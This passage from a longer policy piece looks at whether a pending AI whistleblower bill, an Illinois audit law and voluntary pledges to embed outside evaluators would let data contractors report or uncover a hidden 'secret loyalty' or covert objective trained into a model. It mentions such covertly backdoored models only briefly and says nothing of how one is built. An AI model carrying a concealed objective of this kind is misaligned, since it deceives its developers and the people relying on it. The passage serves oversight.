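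The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is still a bill. It would protect employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of federal law or a failure to deal with a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. A contractor with good evidence of a secret loyalty might therefore be protected, but one with only a vague suspicion about a guideline would have a weaker claim.

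An Illinois law requires audits of AI developers starting in 2028. An audit does not depend on anyone reporting a concern, so it could uncover a problem in contractors' work that none of them had noticed, but only if the auditors examine training data and ask who benefits from it. An auditor who checked only whether a company had followed its published safety plan could miss a covert objective. An audit requirement also does not by itself protect a contractor who takes a suspicion to the auditor.

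The newest commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. These evaluators could come close to the independent reviewer described above, provided they can read the training data and executives cannot choose which projects they see. A promise to admit evaluators does not by itself give anyone the right to approach them, so the companies would also have to extend protection to contractors and to people who only suspect a problem. An annotator at a staffing firm would first need to know that the evaluators exist and how to reach them.
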